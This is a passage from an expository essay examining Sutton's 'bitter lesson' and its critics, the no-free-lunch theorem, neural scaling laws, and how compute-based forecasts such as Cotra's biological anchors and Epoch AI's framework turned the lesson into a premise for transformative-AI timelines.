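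Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that this objection also applies to language models, because they work thanks to the scale of human data and not just computation. The models learn mostly from text that nobody labelled for the purpose, but people had already put knowledge into that text when they wrote it.

Brooks was also worried about hardware. He wrote that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Power was another limit, since a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts and a human brain needs 20. Many of the networks of 2019 were so expensive to train that only very large companies could afford it, which he called unsustainable.

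As a prediction about training, this was premature. The compute used in notable training runs kept growing quickly, because companies bought more chips as well as better ones. Sutton, however, had given the falling price of computing as his explanation, not growing budgets. In undated notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen guessed that computing power per dollar might still grow a millionfold over the next few decades, and that the lesson would lose force only gradually. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, and computing power per dollar would have to keep doubling every 18 months to fit them into thirty years, so he was assuming little of the slowdown that worried Brooks.

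### Knowledge inside the winning systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had already questioned in early 2018 whether DeepMind's game programs really learned from scratch. Engineers gave AlphaZero its tree search, a method of looking ahead through possible moves, so the program didn't have to learn it from its games. Marcus counted this tree search as innate structure, like the abilities an animal has at birth.

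Sutton can easily answer this, because search is one of the two general methods he recommends. A commenter on *the bitter lesson is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited AlphaGo's mixture of tree search and learned evaluation as a perfect example of what Sutton meant. DeepMind also showed in 2019 that engineers could remove more of the innate structure. Its program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves instead of computing them from the rules, though it kept the tree search.

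Marcus and Sutton therefore disagree less about AlphaZero than about what else to build in. Marcus proposed ways of representing objects, places and causes, while Sutton listed space and objects among the things researchers should leave for the system to discover. Board games can't settle this disagreement, because their pieces and squares are already defined.

Shimon Whiteson, a researcher at Oxford, replied to Sutton on Twitter. A newsletter from the time, Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning*, quotes him as saying that the history of AI is one of successfully using human knowledge. In his account, researchers tried many ideas and discarded the 99% that failed. The ideas they kept included convolution and recurrence, in which a network carries information forward from one step of a sequence to the next. Whiteson thought the remaining 1% was as crucial to modern AI as the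 computing power.

On this view, knowledge is worth building in if it still helps when there is far more compute. Sutton could agree, since he objected to knowledge that later limits a system. But it is hard to tell beforehand which knowledge will keep helping and which will become a limit. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested encoding knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and admitted that it is "not at all obvious how to do that". If nobody can do it reliably, researchers have to find the useful 1% by trial and error, as Whiteson described.

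### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

A learning system must have some inductive bias, whether or not Marcus's list is the right one. David Wolpert proved this in the 1990s with his no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example about oatmeal. Every morning someone predicts whether the day's bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories.

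Suppose two people both guess T on the first day. After that, one predicts the same as the day before and the other predicts the opposite. They make the following numbers of mistakes:

| History | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

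Both strategies get 12 of 24 predictions wrong, as does each of the other 126 possible strategies. A strategy that does well in some histories does equally badly in others. In general, if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data, which is no better than guessing.

The theorem doesn't imply that every problem is equally likely. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that it is a recommendation to assume this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that assuming it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight histories are equally likely, two tasty breakfasts give no information about the third. People can learn about oatmeal only if some histories are more likely than others, and only if their way of predicting favours those histories.

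This still leaves open which bias to choose. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the rule

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, if one counts around a clock with 19 hours, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone must still assume that the next problem will resemble the earlier ones.

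The theorem doesn't imply that each domain needs its own specially designed method, though people sometimes cite it for that claim, which would count against Sutton. A single broad bias could suit many domains if their data have something in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do, because a short program can reproduce much of the regularity in real data but almost none in random data. They rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into "pictures" and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure for convolution to exploit.

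In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that, for search, the theorem applies to a finite set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this strict condition. For example, if the problem is to find the highest point on a map, shuffling all the heights produces something that no longer looks like a landscape.

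The theorem also doesn't specify how much bias a system needs. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) proposes measuring bias in bits, as the extra information needed to reach a given error rate when starting from a broad set of possible networks. By this measure, models that generalise about equally well on a task supply similar amounts of bias. The amount doesn't depend on whether a person worked out the bias or it came from a general preference for simple patterns, so the measure can't be used to settle the dispute between Sutton and his critics.

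### Data and extrapolation

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought that the right amount of built-in knowledge depends on how much data there is. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes his reply, which called the bias-variance trade-off "the most fundamental lesson" of machine learning. For predictions scored by squared error,

average error = bias² + variance + noise

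Bias here means the systematic error that comes from wrong assumptions, which is narrower than inductive bias. Variance is the error that comes from the particular examples the system happened to receive, and noise is the error that no method can predict. More data reduces variance but not bias.

In a made-up case that ignores noise, a model with built-in assumptions has an error of 4 + 100/n after n examples, and a flexible model has an error of 900/n. With 100 examples, the first model has the lower error, 5 compared with 9. The errors are equal at 200 examples. By 1,000, the flexible model's error is 0.9, while the other's is 4.1 and can't fall below 4. This is Sutton's pattern, in which built-in assumptions help early but lead to a plateau, with data in place of compute.

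If the assumptions are exactly true, the 4 disappears and the flexible model never catches up. It always needs nine times as many examples to reach the same error. A plateau therefore occurs only if the built-in knowledge is wrong or incomplete. Some assumptions in physics and chemistry are exactly true. For example, rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged. According to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), researchers who train networks to predict how atoms interact still disagree about whether to build such facts in or let the networks learn them.

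Even true knowledge may not be worth building into a model if data are plentiful. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who described most methods that stop helping at scale as "extra training data in disguise". In the example, a ninefold saving in data matters a great deal at 100 examples but very little at a billion.

Welling also thought that "the trouble starts when we need to extrapolate", a line quoted in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025). More data help only if they cover the situations in which people will use the system. Astronomers worked out the law of gravitation from the motions of planets, but engineers can use it to plan a moon landing, which is nothing like those motions. Welling's own example was the self-driving car, which he thought would need built-in knowledge such as physics.

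Sutton could answer that a large and varied enough dataset leaves fewer situations uncovered, and that a good learner might discover the physics by itself. Welling also expected learned models to fill some of the gaps by generating examples. But he had identified a condition that Sutton's essay doesn't discuss, which is that compute must be able to produce the data. A program can generate its own practice games, but someone has to record how other drivers behave, so growth in compute alone is a poor guide to progress on problems like driving.

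### Is convolution knowledge?

Brooks and Whiteson both used convolution as a counterexample. The sizes in AlexNet's first layer give an idea of how much it builds in. A photograph enters the network as about 150,000 numbers, and the first layer produces about 290,000. If each output depended on every input through its own weight, the layer would need about 44 billion weights. AlexNet has 35,000 there, thanks to two assumptions:

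- Each output depends only on a small patch of the picture, 11 pixels by 11. With three colours, this means 363 inputs instead of 150,000, so the layer needs about 400 times less calculation.
- The same filters apply at all 3,025 positions in the picture. This reduces the number of weights another 3,000-fold. The amount of calculation stays the same, but the network has far less to learn from its examples.

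Nobody would build the unrestricted layer at that size, but Brooks was probably right that learning these facts from pictures would have required many orders of magnitude more computation in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also attributes the large lead of convolutional networks over plain ones in vision to this built-in treatment of space.

Convolution builds in human knowledge about pictures, but it's also fairly general, since the same design works for Go boards and sound recordings. It looks general compared with SIFT but specialised compared with a plain network. Generality is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, and Sutton's claim should be about which of two methods has less built in.

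Read that way, the later history favours Sutton. Ebtekar and colleagues note that since the essay appeared, convolutional networks have largely given way to methods with weaker built-in structure. The main successors are transformers, which learn which parts of the input to combine. Brooks's example turned out to be a stage in Sutton's pattern, but a long one. A vision researcher who had rejected convolution on principle in 2012 would have spent years getting worse results than people who used it. Nielsen similarly suspects that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

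### The chips that happened to exist

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered another explanation for why some methods win. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, she argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Convolutional networks, for example, had existed for decades but became dominant only after researchers began to run them on graphics chips. Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, but the chips also happen to be very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does.

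The choice of hardware can greatly change how many machines it takes to train a network. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores on about 1,000 machines to train a network that learned to detect cats in images taken from videos. A year later, a team from Stanford and the chip maker Nvidia trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

Hooker gives capsule networks as an example of an idea that suited the available hardware poorly. These networks aimed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics chips, so researchers could do much less with them for the same money. Brooks had raised a related worry in 2019, warning that chips designed around one kind of network would lock the field into particular solutions.

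A defender of Sutton could reply that a method has to run well on real machines to exploit computation, and that manufacturers eventually build chips for whatever works. This reply has some merit, since Google had been making chips for neural networks since the mid-2010s. But a successful method also attracts better chips, which make it more successful. Some of the victories that Sutton credits to general methods may therefore have come from methods that suited the chips. Forecasts based on past gains per FLOP rely on the record of methods that fitted the hardware, and a new method may not gain as much from the same amount of computation.

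### Could anything refute the lesson?

In 2019 Sutton counted convolution among the general methods that had beaten SIFT. Now that transformers have displaced convolution, one could just as easily count it as human knowledge that lost to a more general method. If people decide which methods are general by looking at which ones won, the lesson is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

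Its time limit is just as vague. Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He also objects to the choice of problems. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and he thinks that excluding these as "not AI" just rules out the counterexamples by definition. He adds that human understanding has done far more than Moore's law to advance the factoring of large numbers. Katherine Bailey also addresses the choice of problems in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019). She argues that researchers need well-defined measures of success, and that anything so well defined is likely to be solvable by search and learning without what people would call intelligence.

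In slides from 2026, Rogers separates a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. The soft reading could be false, but it is a claim about the past. Only the hard reading is a prediction, and it goes well beyond Sutton's essay, in which he never claimed that existing methods were sufficient.

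A version between these two could be tested as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, choose a range of tasks that have a clear score but for which nobody can write down a correct procedure. This excludes calculators and factoring by a rule stated in advance.
2. Ask people who don't know the results to rank the competing methods by how much designers would have to change to use each one in an unrelated domain.
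3. Run every method with budgets that span four orders of magnitude, and give each the same data and the same amount of tuning. Record both FLOP and dollars, because Hooker's argument implies that the two may produce different winners.
4. Predict that in at least three-quarters of the tasks, the less specialised method gains more from each tenfold increase and is ahead at the largest budget.

Four orders of magnitude corresponds to about twenty years of falling computing prices, which seems a fair meaning for "the long run". The threshold of three-quarters is arbitrary, but anyone can set it in advance. If the specialised methods mostly kept their lead, or both kinds of method gained equally from extra compute, this version of the lesson would be false.

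Sutton's critics suggested where the bitter lesson might fail. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who knew of problems in particle physics where ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless but models work once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought the lesson applies more "where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically".

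## How forecasters turned the claim into a premise, 2020 to 2023

To predict a date from the growth of compute, a forecaster needs to know how much a method improves with each increase. Sutton's essay gave no such figure, but ten months after it appeared, a group at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published one for language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues.

### A measured return on compute

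In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on text from web pages. These networks read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to every possible next token. The researchers scored each network by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3, and raising that probability to 14% would lower the loss to about 2.

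As compute increased, the loss fell along a smooth curve. A fitted curve of this kind is a scaling law, and its general form is

error = floor + A × compute^(−α)

The floor is the error that remains however much compute a network gets, since nobody can predict every word another person will write. The constant A sets the size of the rest of the error, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the error above the floor by 10^α.

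Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor because they saw no sign of flattening, although they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. They put α at about 0.05 for networks that make the best use of their compute. At that value, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. These returns are small but very regular, and the curve held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

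The shape of the network mattered little by comparison. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This fits Sutton's view that scale matters more than clever design, but both networks were transformers, which people had invented only three years earlier.

Training a transformer takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. For this much compute, the 2020 formula gives a loss of about 1.8. For 10^35 FLOP, an amount that forecasters soon took seriously, it gives about 0.5, which means giving the right token a probability of about 60%. Real text is almost certainly less predictable than that, so the formula must stop holding somewhere between these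 two amounts of compute.

The curve also doesn't show the loss at which a network could do a scientist's job. A forecaster can use a scaling law to predict how much an increase in compute will reduce error, but needs another way to estimate how much compute a given capability requires.

### Chinchilla's correction

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a network 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they favored a larger network because it reaches a lower loss from the same number of tokens.

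In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate as compute increases. A tenfold increase in compute should make each about 3.2 times larger. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla used four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, criticised one of the team's three estimation methods, whose reported margins of error were implausibly small, but its own fit also supported equal growth.

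The correction left the main idea intact, since loss still fell predictably with compute, but it showed that the 2020 curve described an inefficient way of using that compute. Researchers got a better model from the same amount of compute by changing one ratio, a small example of an insight substituting for extra hardware. The new ratio also made data more important. If data must grow with the square root of compute, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much data.

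### The scaling hypothesis

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but the model could attempt tasks such as translation after seeing a few examples in its input. In the 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that one should expect this from larger networks. A network first learns the easy regularities, such as spelling and grammar. After that, it can reduce its remaining errors only by learning more of what the text is about. For example, the best way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to be able to add. Gwern's strong version of the hypothesis was that researchers already had architectures that would develop increasingly sophisticated abilities if people simply trained larger versions.

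Sutton's claim is weaker than the scaling hypothesis because it compares two kinds of method without asserting that either will reach general intelligence. If transformers stopped improving in 2030 and researchers replaced them with a new learning method that contained even less built-in knowledge, Sutton would be right even though the scaling hypothesis was wrong. The date of advanced AI would then depend on when somebody invented the new method, which a compute trend can't predict. The scaling hypothesis could also be true without Sutton's claim, if larger transformers would eventually reach general intelligence but a hand-built system got there first with less compute.

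For a forecaster, the scaling hypothesis is therefore the more useful premise. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of forecasts, names it as the assumption behind the period's two main compute-based models, Ajeya Cotra's and Epoch AI's. That's a fair description of their general approach, though Cotra left some probability that the assumption was wrong.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when an AI project could afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's. She imagined a single trained network, with many copies of it doing the work. Her report grew out of discussions with Paul Christiano and with Dario Amodei, who had worked on both "AI and Compute" and the 2020 scaling laws, though she wrote that the conclusions were her own.

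Cotra tried to estimate how hard it would be to find the program, which Moravec had mostly left out. She assumed that training would find it, as it does for existing networks, and asked how much compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020. She allowed researchers a few years to adapt those algorithms, so she wasn't assuming that they would just enlarge GPT-3.

Her main calculation starts from the brain:

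1. She took 10^15 FLOP per second as the computing power of a human brain, following a review by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. She raised this to 10^16 for a transformative model, because the networks of 2020 were probably less efficient than brains.
2. Networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per weight, so she divided by about 30 to get 3 × 10^14 weights. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.
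3. She estimated how many training examples a network of that size would need, and how long each example would last.

The compute for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the FLOP the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, a subjective second is about three or four words. P is the number of weights, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of examples. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word has a horizon of under a second, while learning to run a company might have a horizon of months or years.

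Cotra gave the example of a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed it would have 3 × 10^9 weights, use 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and have a horizon of one hour. Training it would take about 6.5 × 10^10 examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million. She suggested this cost could explain why nobody had built one.

For a transformative model with a horizon of about nine hours, the central values give 6.5 × 10^14 examples and about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra gave each factor a range, and the median of her results was lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

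### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra considered the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought any value between one second and several years was plausible, so she split this calculation into three versions. Three other anchors use different biological quantities:

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
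| Short horizon | brain-sized network, typical horizon of 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many weights as the genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, typical horizon of 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, typical horizon of a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
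| None of these | more than every anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. Cotra raised this lifetime figure a thousandfold, partly because machines already needed far more experience than people do. For example, a person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. She also assigned less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a little more compute than that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. This second adjustment removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

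To estimate evolution's computation, Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a small worm performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, they would have performed 10^41 FLOP. Moravec had counted evolution's survival experiments but never converted them into computation. Cotra treated her figure as close to a ceiling, with a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than she estimated evolution used in a single second, so by that measure it should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

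The comparison supports her in part, but StarCraft programs had a precise score and could practise as much as their makers could afford. Evolution also had to produce bodies that could survive and reproduce, while AlphaStar only had to win at StarCraft. It's hard to say how much evidence success at a game gives about the cost of training an AI scientist.

Cotra based her case for long horizons on how people learn. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and doubted that researchers could design a learning algorithm that good by hand. The alternative was to train a network on the task of learning, a method called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar over generations lasting months or years, so each training example might need to last that long.

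She had several reasons to think the horizon could be shorter. People can judge individual steps before the final result is known, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A network can also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. OpenAI's Dota program played well in matches of about 20 minutes, with a training horizon of only about two minutes. These arguments led her to give the medium horizon the largest weight.

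The weights come from this sort of judgement, and Cotra wrote that they depend on intuitions that differ between people. From the table, the middle of her distribution appears to be near the medium-horizon anchor, because the anchors that require less compute have a combined weight of 35% and the medium one brings the total to 65%. Someone who moved 20 points from the medium to the short horizon would lower the middle by perhaps two orders of magnitude without disputing any of her measurements.

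### Does the report cite Sutton?

In Part 3 of her report, Cotra derives these requirements from biology, the behaviour of existing networks, and what companies had and hadn't managed to build. She doesn't cite Sutton or mention the bitter lesson there.

Some of her judgements are still very close to his. For example, she expected an automated search to find a better learning algorithm than people could design. She also gave little weight to the idea that researchers would quickly find a compact, genome-like architecture, because doing so would require much more specific knowledge of how brains develop.

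She treated this as a practical judgement about what researchers could do in a few years, so it is narrower than Sutton's claim about the long run. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, and listed ways it could fail. For example, the training algorithm might get stuck on poor solutions however large the network was.

### When the compute becomes affordable

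The other half of Cotra's model estimates how quickly an AI project's resources will catch up with the requirement. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, describes the three trends she used:

- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the training requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The limits range from one to five orders of magnitude.
- **Prices.** The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after improving by about six orders of magnitude.
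- **Spending.** After 2025, the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

For each year, the model calculates how much compute the largest project can afford and the probability that this is enough. The probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra reported her own median as 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

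In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, called the biological anchors forecast the most informative he had found, though he considered its complexity and many assumptions to be drawbacks. He later defended it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. As its title suggests, the method is better suited to setting bounds than to giving a precise date. The evolution anchor is useful as a rough upper limit even if no one would ever train a system that way, but the median depends heavily on the weights given to the different anchors.

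### Epoch's framework and its citation of Sutton

In 2023, three years after Cotra's report, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* made the link with the bitter lesson explicit. It argues that the availability of useful compute is the most important factor in AI progress and will probably remain so. It cites Sutton's essay for the history. Many researchers had expected general AI to come from the right theory of intelligence, but impressive results repeatedly came only after computing was cheap enough for simple, "blind" techniques to work.

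That is a fair use of the essay. But the framework depends on compute continuing to matter more than data and algorithms, and it includes separate arguments for this.

Epoch relied on Chinchilla's result that the amount of training data needed grows only with the square root of compute. It cited an estimate that the internet had enough low-quality text for training sets to keep growing until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. Networks might also learn from images, video, or data generated by other networks. Epoch accepted that scarce data could delay the automation of particular tasks, and that robots may have trouble applying what they learn in simulation to the real world. Its claim about compute is therefore strongest for work that people can do at a computer.

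Even if the data requirement grows only with the square root of compute, it becomes very large over a long extrapolation. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^35 FLOP that followed the same rule would need some 400,000 times as much data. Better algorithms would reduce this, and forecasters may count on them for a large part of the increase. Still, a forecaster who projects compute that far has to explain where the extra data would come from.

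Epoch AI argued that faster hardware could be driving progress in algorithms. In several areas, including chess engines and programs for solving logical problems, algorithms had improved at roughly the same rate as hardware. This match would be a coincidence if better algorithms came purely from theoretical insight. Faster hardware could explain it if some good ideas work only at large scale or if, as Moravec had argued, testing ideas takes a lot of compute.

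Epoch called this conclusion speculative. The match could also arise because a field that attracts more money and people gets better hardware and better algorithms at the same time, without either causing the other. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare researchers with similar ideas and support but different amounts of compute.

The framework also had to connect compute with useful abilities, since lower loss matters only if it helps a network do something. It cites a 2023 study by David Owen, which found that loss predicted results fairly well on most of the tasks he examined. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as networks grow, but average scores over many tasks rise more smoothly. Epoch thought economic value would behave like these averages, because most jobs involve many skills. One missing skill can still prevent a system from doing a particular job unsupervised,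 even if Epoch is right about the economy as a whole.

The framework gave a 47% probability of transformative AI before 2043. Cotra's model had given the same probability for 2050.

### A requirement without a brain

Epoch AI also looked for a compute requirement that didn't depend on biology. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws to bound the compute needed for a transformative model, then combines that bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms.

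The bound rests on the idea that a network would be very capable if even an expert judge couldn't tell its long pieces of work from a person's. In the scaling-law formula, the part of the loss above the floor measures how quickly an ideal judge gathers evidence of the difference. If this gap is 0.01 per token, the judge has 4.6 units of evidence after about 460 tokens, or odds of 100 to 1. For the judge to need 46,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, to reach the same odds, the gap must be a hundred times smaller. If α is 0.15, shrinking it that much takes about 2 × 10^13 times as much compute.

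This gives an upper bound because a system could transform the economy without being able to imitate people so well. Kaplan and colleagues could fit their data without including the floor, but here the whole estimate depends on how far the loss is above it. The floor has to be estimated by extrapolating a curve, and a small error matters a great deal when the loss is close to it.

### From the lesson to a date

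Getting from Sutton's claim to a date takes several more premises:

| Premise | Support in Sutton's essay | What forecasters added |
|---|---|---|
| General methods win in the long run | Yes, this is its main claim, with four cases | Further examples from deep learning |
| A known method keeps improving with compute | Partial: search and learning in general, but no particular architecture | Scaling laws for transformers |
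| Someone can bound the training requirement | None | Brains, evolution, or the imitation of human text |
| The supply of compute grows predictably | Partial: it assumes exponentially cheaper computing | Trends in prices, spending and algorithms |
| Nothing else runs short first | None | Arguments about data, with some probability of failure |

Sutton best supports the premise that general methods beat hand-built systems, but this is the premise that a forecast date depends on least. If a hand-built system beat the general methods, transformative AI could arrive before anyone had enough compute for the brute-force route. The compute-based date would then be too late, but it would still be a valid upper limit. Sutton's history mostly gives forecasters a reason to expect learning systems to keep improving after sceptics think they have reached their limit.

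A forecast assumes that a known method will keep improving far beyond the range in which it has been tested. The scaling laws supported continued improvement over eight orders of magnitude, but going from GPT-3 to an estimated requirement of 10^35 FLOP extends the trend by more than eleven. A forecaster can be right about AI research and still get the date badly wrong if that estimate is wrong or the supply of compute grows more slowly than expected.

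### Why forecasters accepted the premise

Compute appealed to forecasters partly because they could measure it. Epoch AI's summary contrasts FLOP with data and algorithms, which have no standard unit. A forecaster can add up the operations in a training run, look up the price of chips and compare the result with earlier years. This convenience can mislead, because the easiest quantity to measure isn't necessarily the one limiting progress.

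The historical record also supported the claim, since methods such as convolutional networks became practical only decades after their invention, when there was enough compute. Epoch pointed out that training compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, while one measure of algorithms showed only a 44-fold improvement since 2012. The 44-fold figure comes from a single image-recognition task, so it gives only a rough idea of how much algorithms contributed elsewhere.

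Perhaps the most important reason was that compute gave forecasters a reply to the objection that nobody knows the algorithm for general intelligence. Cotra answered that nobody has to know it if a training process can find it. AlexNet, for example, learned to recognise leopards without anyone first writing down how. The forecaster can then ask how many FLOP it might plausibly take to find the unknown insight. In effect, this turns Sutton's advice to leave discoveries to the system into a method of estimation. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method in 2021, arguing that the decisive advance would probably use compute in a quite different way.

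The reply works only if the existing training process can find the program at an affordable cost. But it improved on earlier arguments, in which one side said hardware was nearly sufficient and the other said something was missing. With Cotra's model, a sceptic could reject an anchor, raise the 10% left for "none of these" and see how much the forecast date changed.

### A worked date

Suppose a transformative model requires 10^35 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training run that year used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gap is a factor of 3.3 × 10^11. Effective compute means compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If budgets double each year, chips deliver 1.3 times as much per dollar and algorithms become 1.4 times as efficient, effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year. The wait is then

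log(3.3 × 10^11) / log(3.6) ≈ 20.7 years

which gives a date of about 2041.

As with Moravec's brain estimate, fast growth means that the forecast date depends only weakly on how much compute is required. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP would be within reach in 2028 and the evolution anchor's 10^41 in the early 2050s, so a difference of thirteen orders of magnitude shifts the date by only about 23 years. The dates do depend heavily on the growth rate, however. If effective compute grew 1.9-fold a year instead, every one of these waits would double, and the date for 10^35 FLOP would move to about 2061.

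Cotra's median is later than 2041 mainly because she expected growth to slow. She assumed that the largest run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. With better algorithms since 2020, that equals about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. After that, she assumed that compute prices would halve every 2.5 years, budgets would double every two years, and compute requirements would halve every 2.5 years. Together, these trends increase effective compute only about 2.5-fold a year, so it reaches 10^35 FLOP in about 2045.

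The limits on each trend push the date back further. A budget that starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years reaches 1% of US GDP in the early 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy, which delays the date to about 2046. If algorithms also stop improving once they are a hundred times more efficient than in 2020, the date moves to about 2055. The trends slow gradually in her model, but these simplified versions show how a requirement near 10^35 FLOP can lead to a date around 2052.

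Her median also accounts for the 10% chance that no anchor is high enough, in which case she assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century. The model therefore reaches 50% overall only when affordable compute covers about 56% of the probability spread over the six anchors. The worked example has no such allowance because it treats the requirement as known.

According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and much less on these growth trends. Errors in the trends turned out to matter a lot. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, says her premises were impressively correct but her original date was about twenty years too late.

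## The objection that AI waits for an insight, 2021 to 2026

Cotra's date depends on converting the brain's computation into the amount needed to train an AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), Yudkowsky argued that no such conversion exists. He thought AI would arrive when somebody knew enough to build it on the hardware available at the time, and that nobody could predict when that would be from a hardware trend. He wrote the essay as an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy (Cotra's employer) and others, so most of his opponents' lines are his guesses at what they would say.

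His reasoning can be put as a condition. AI becomes possible in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

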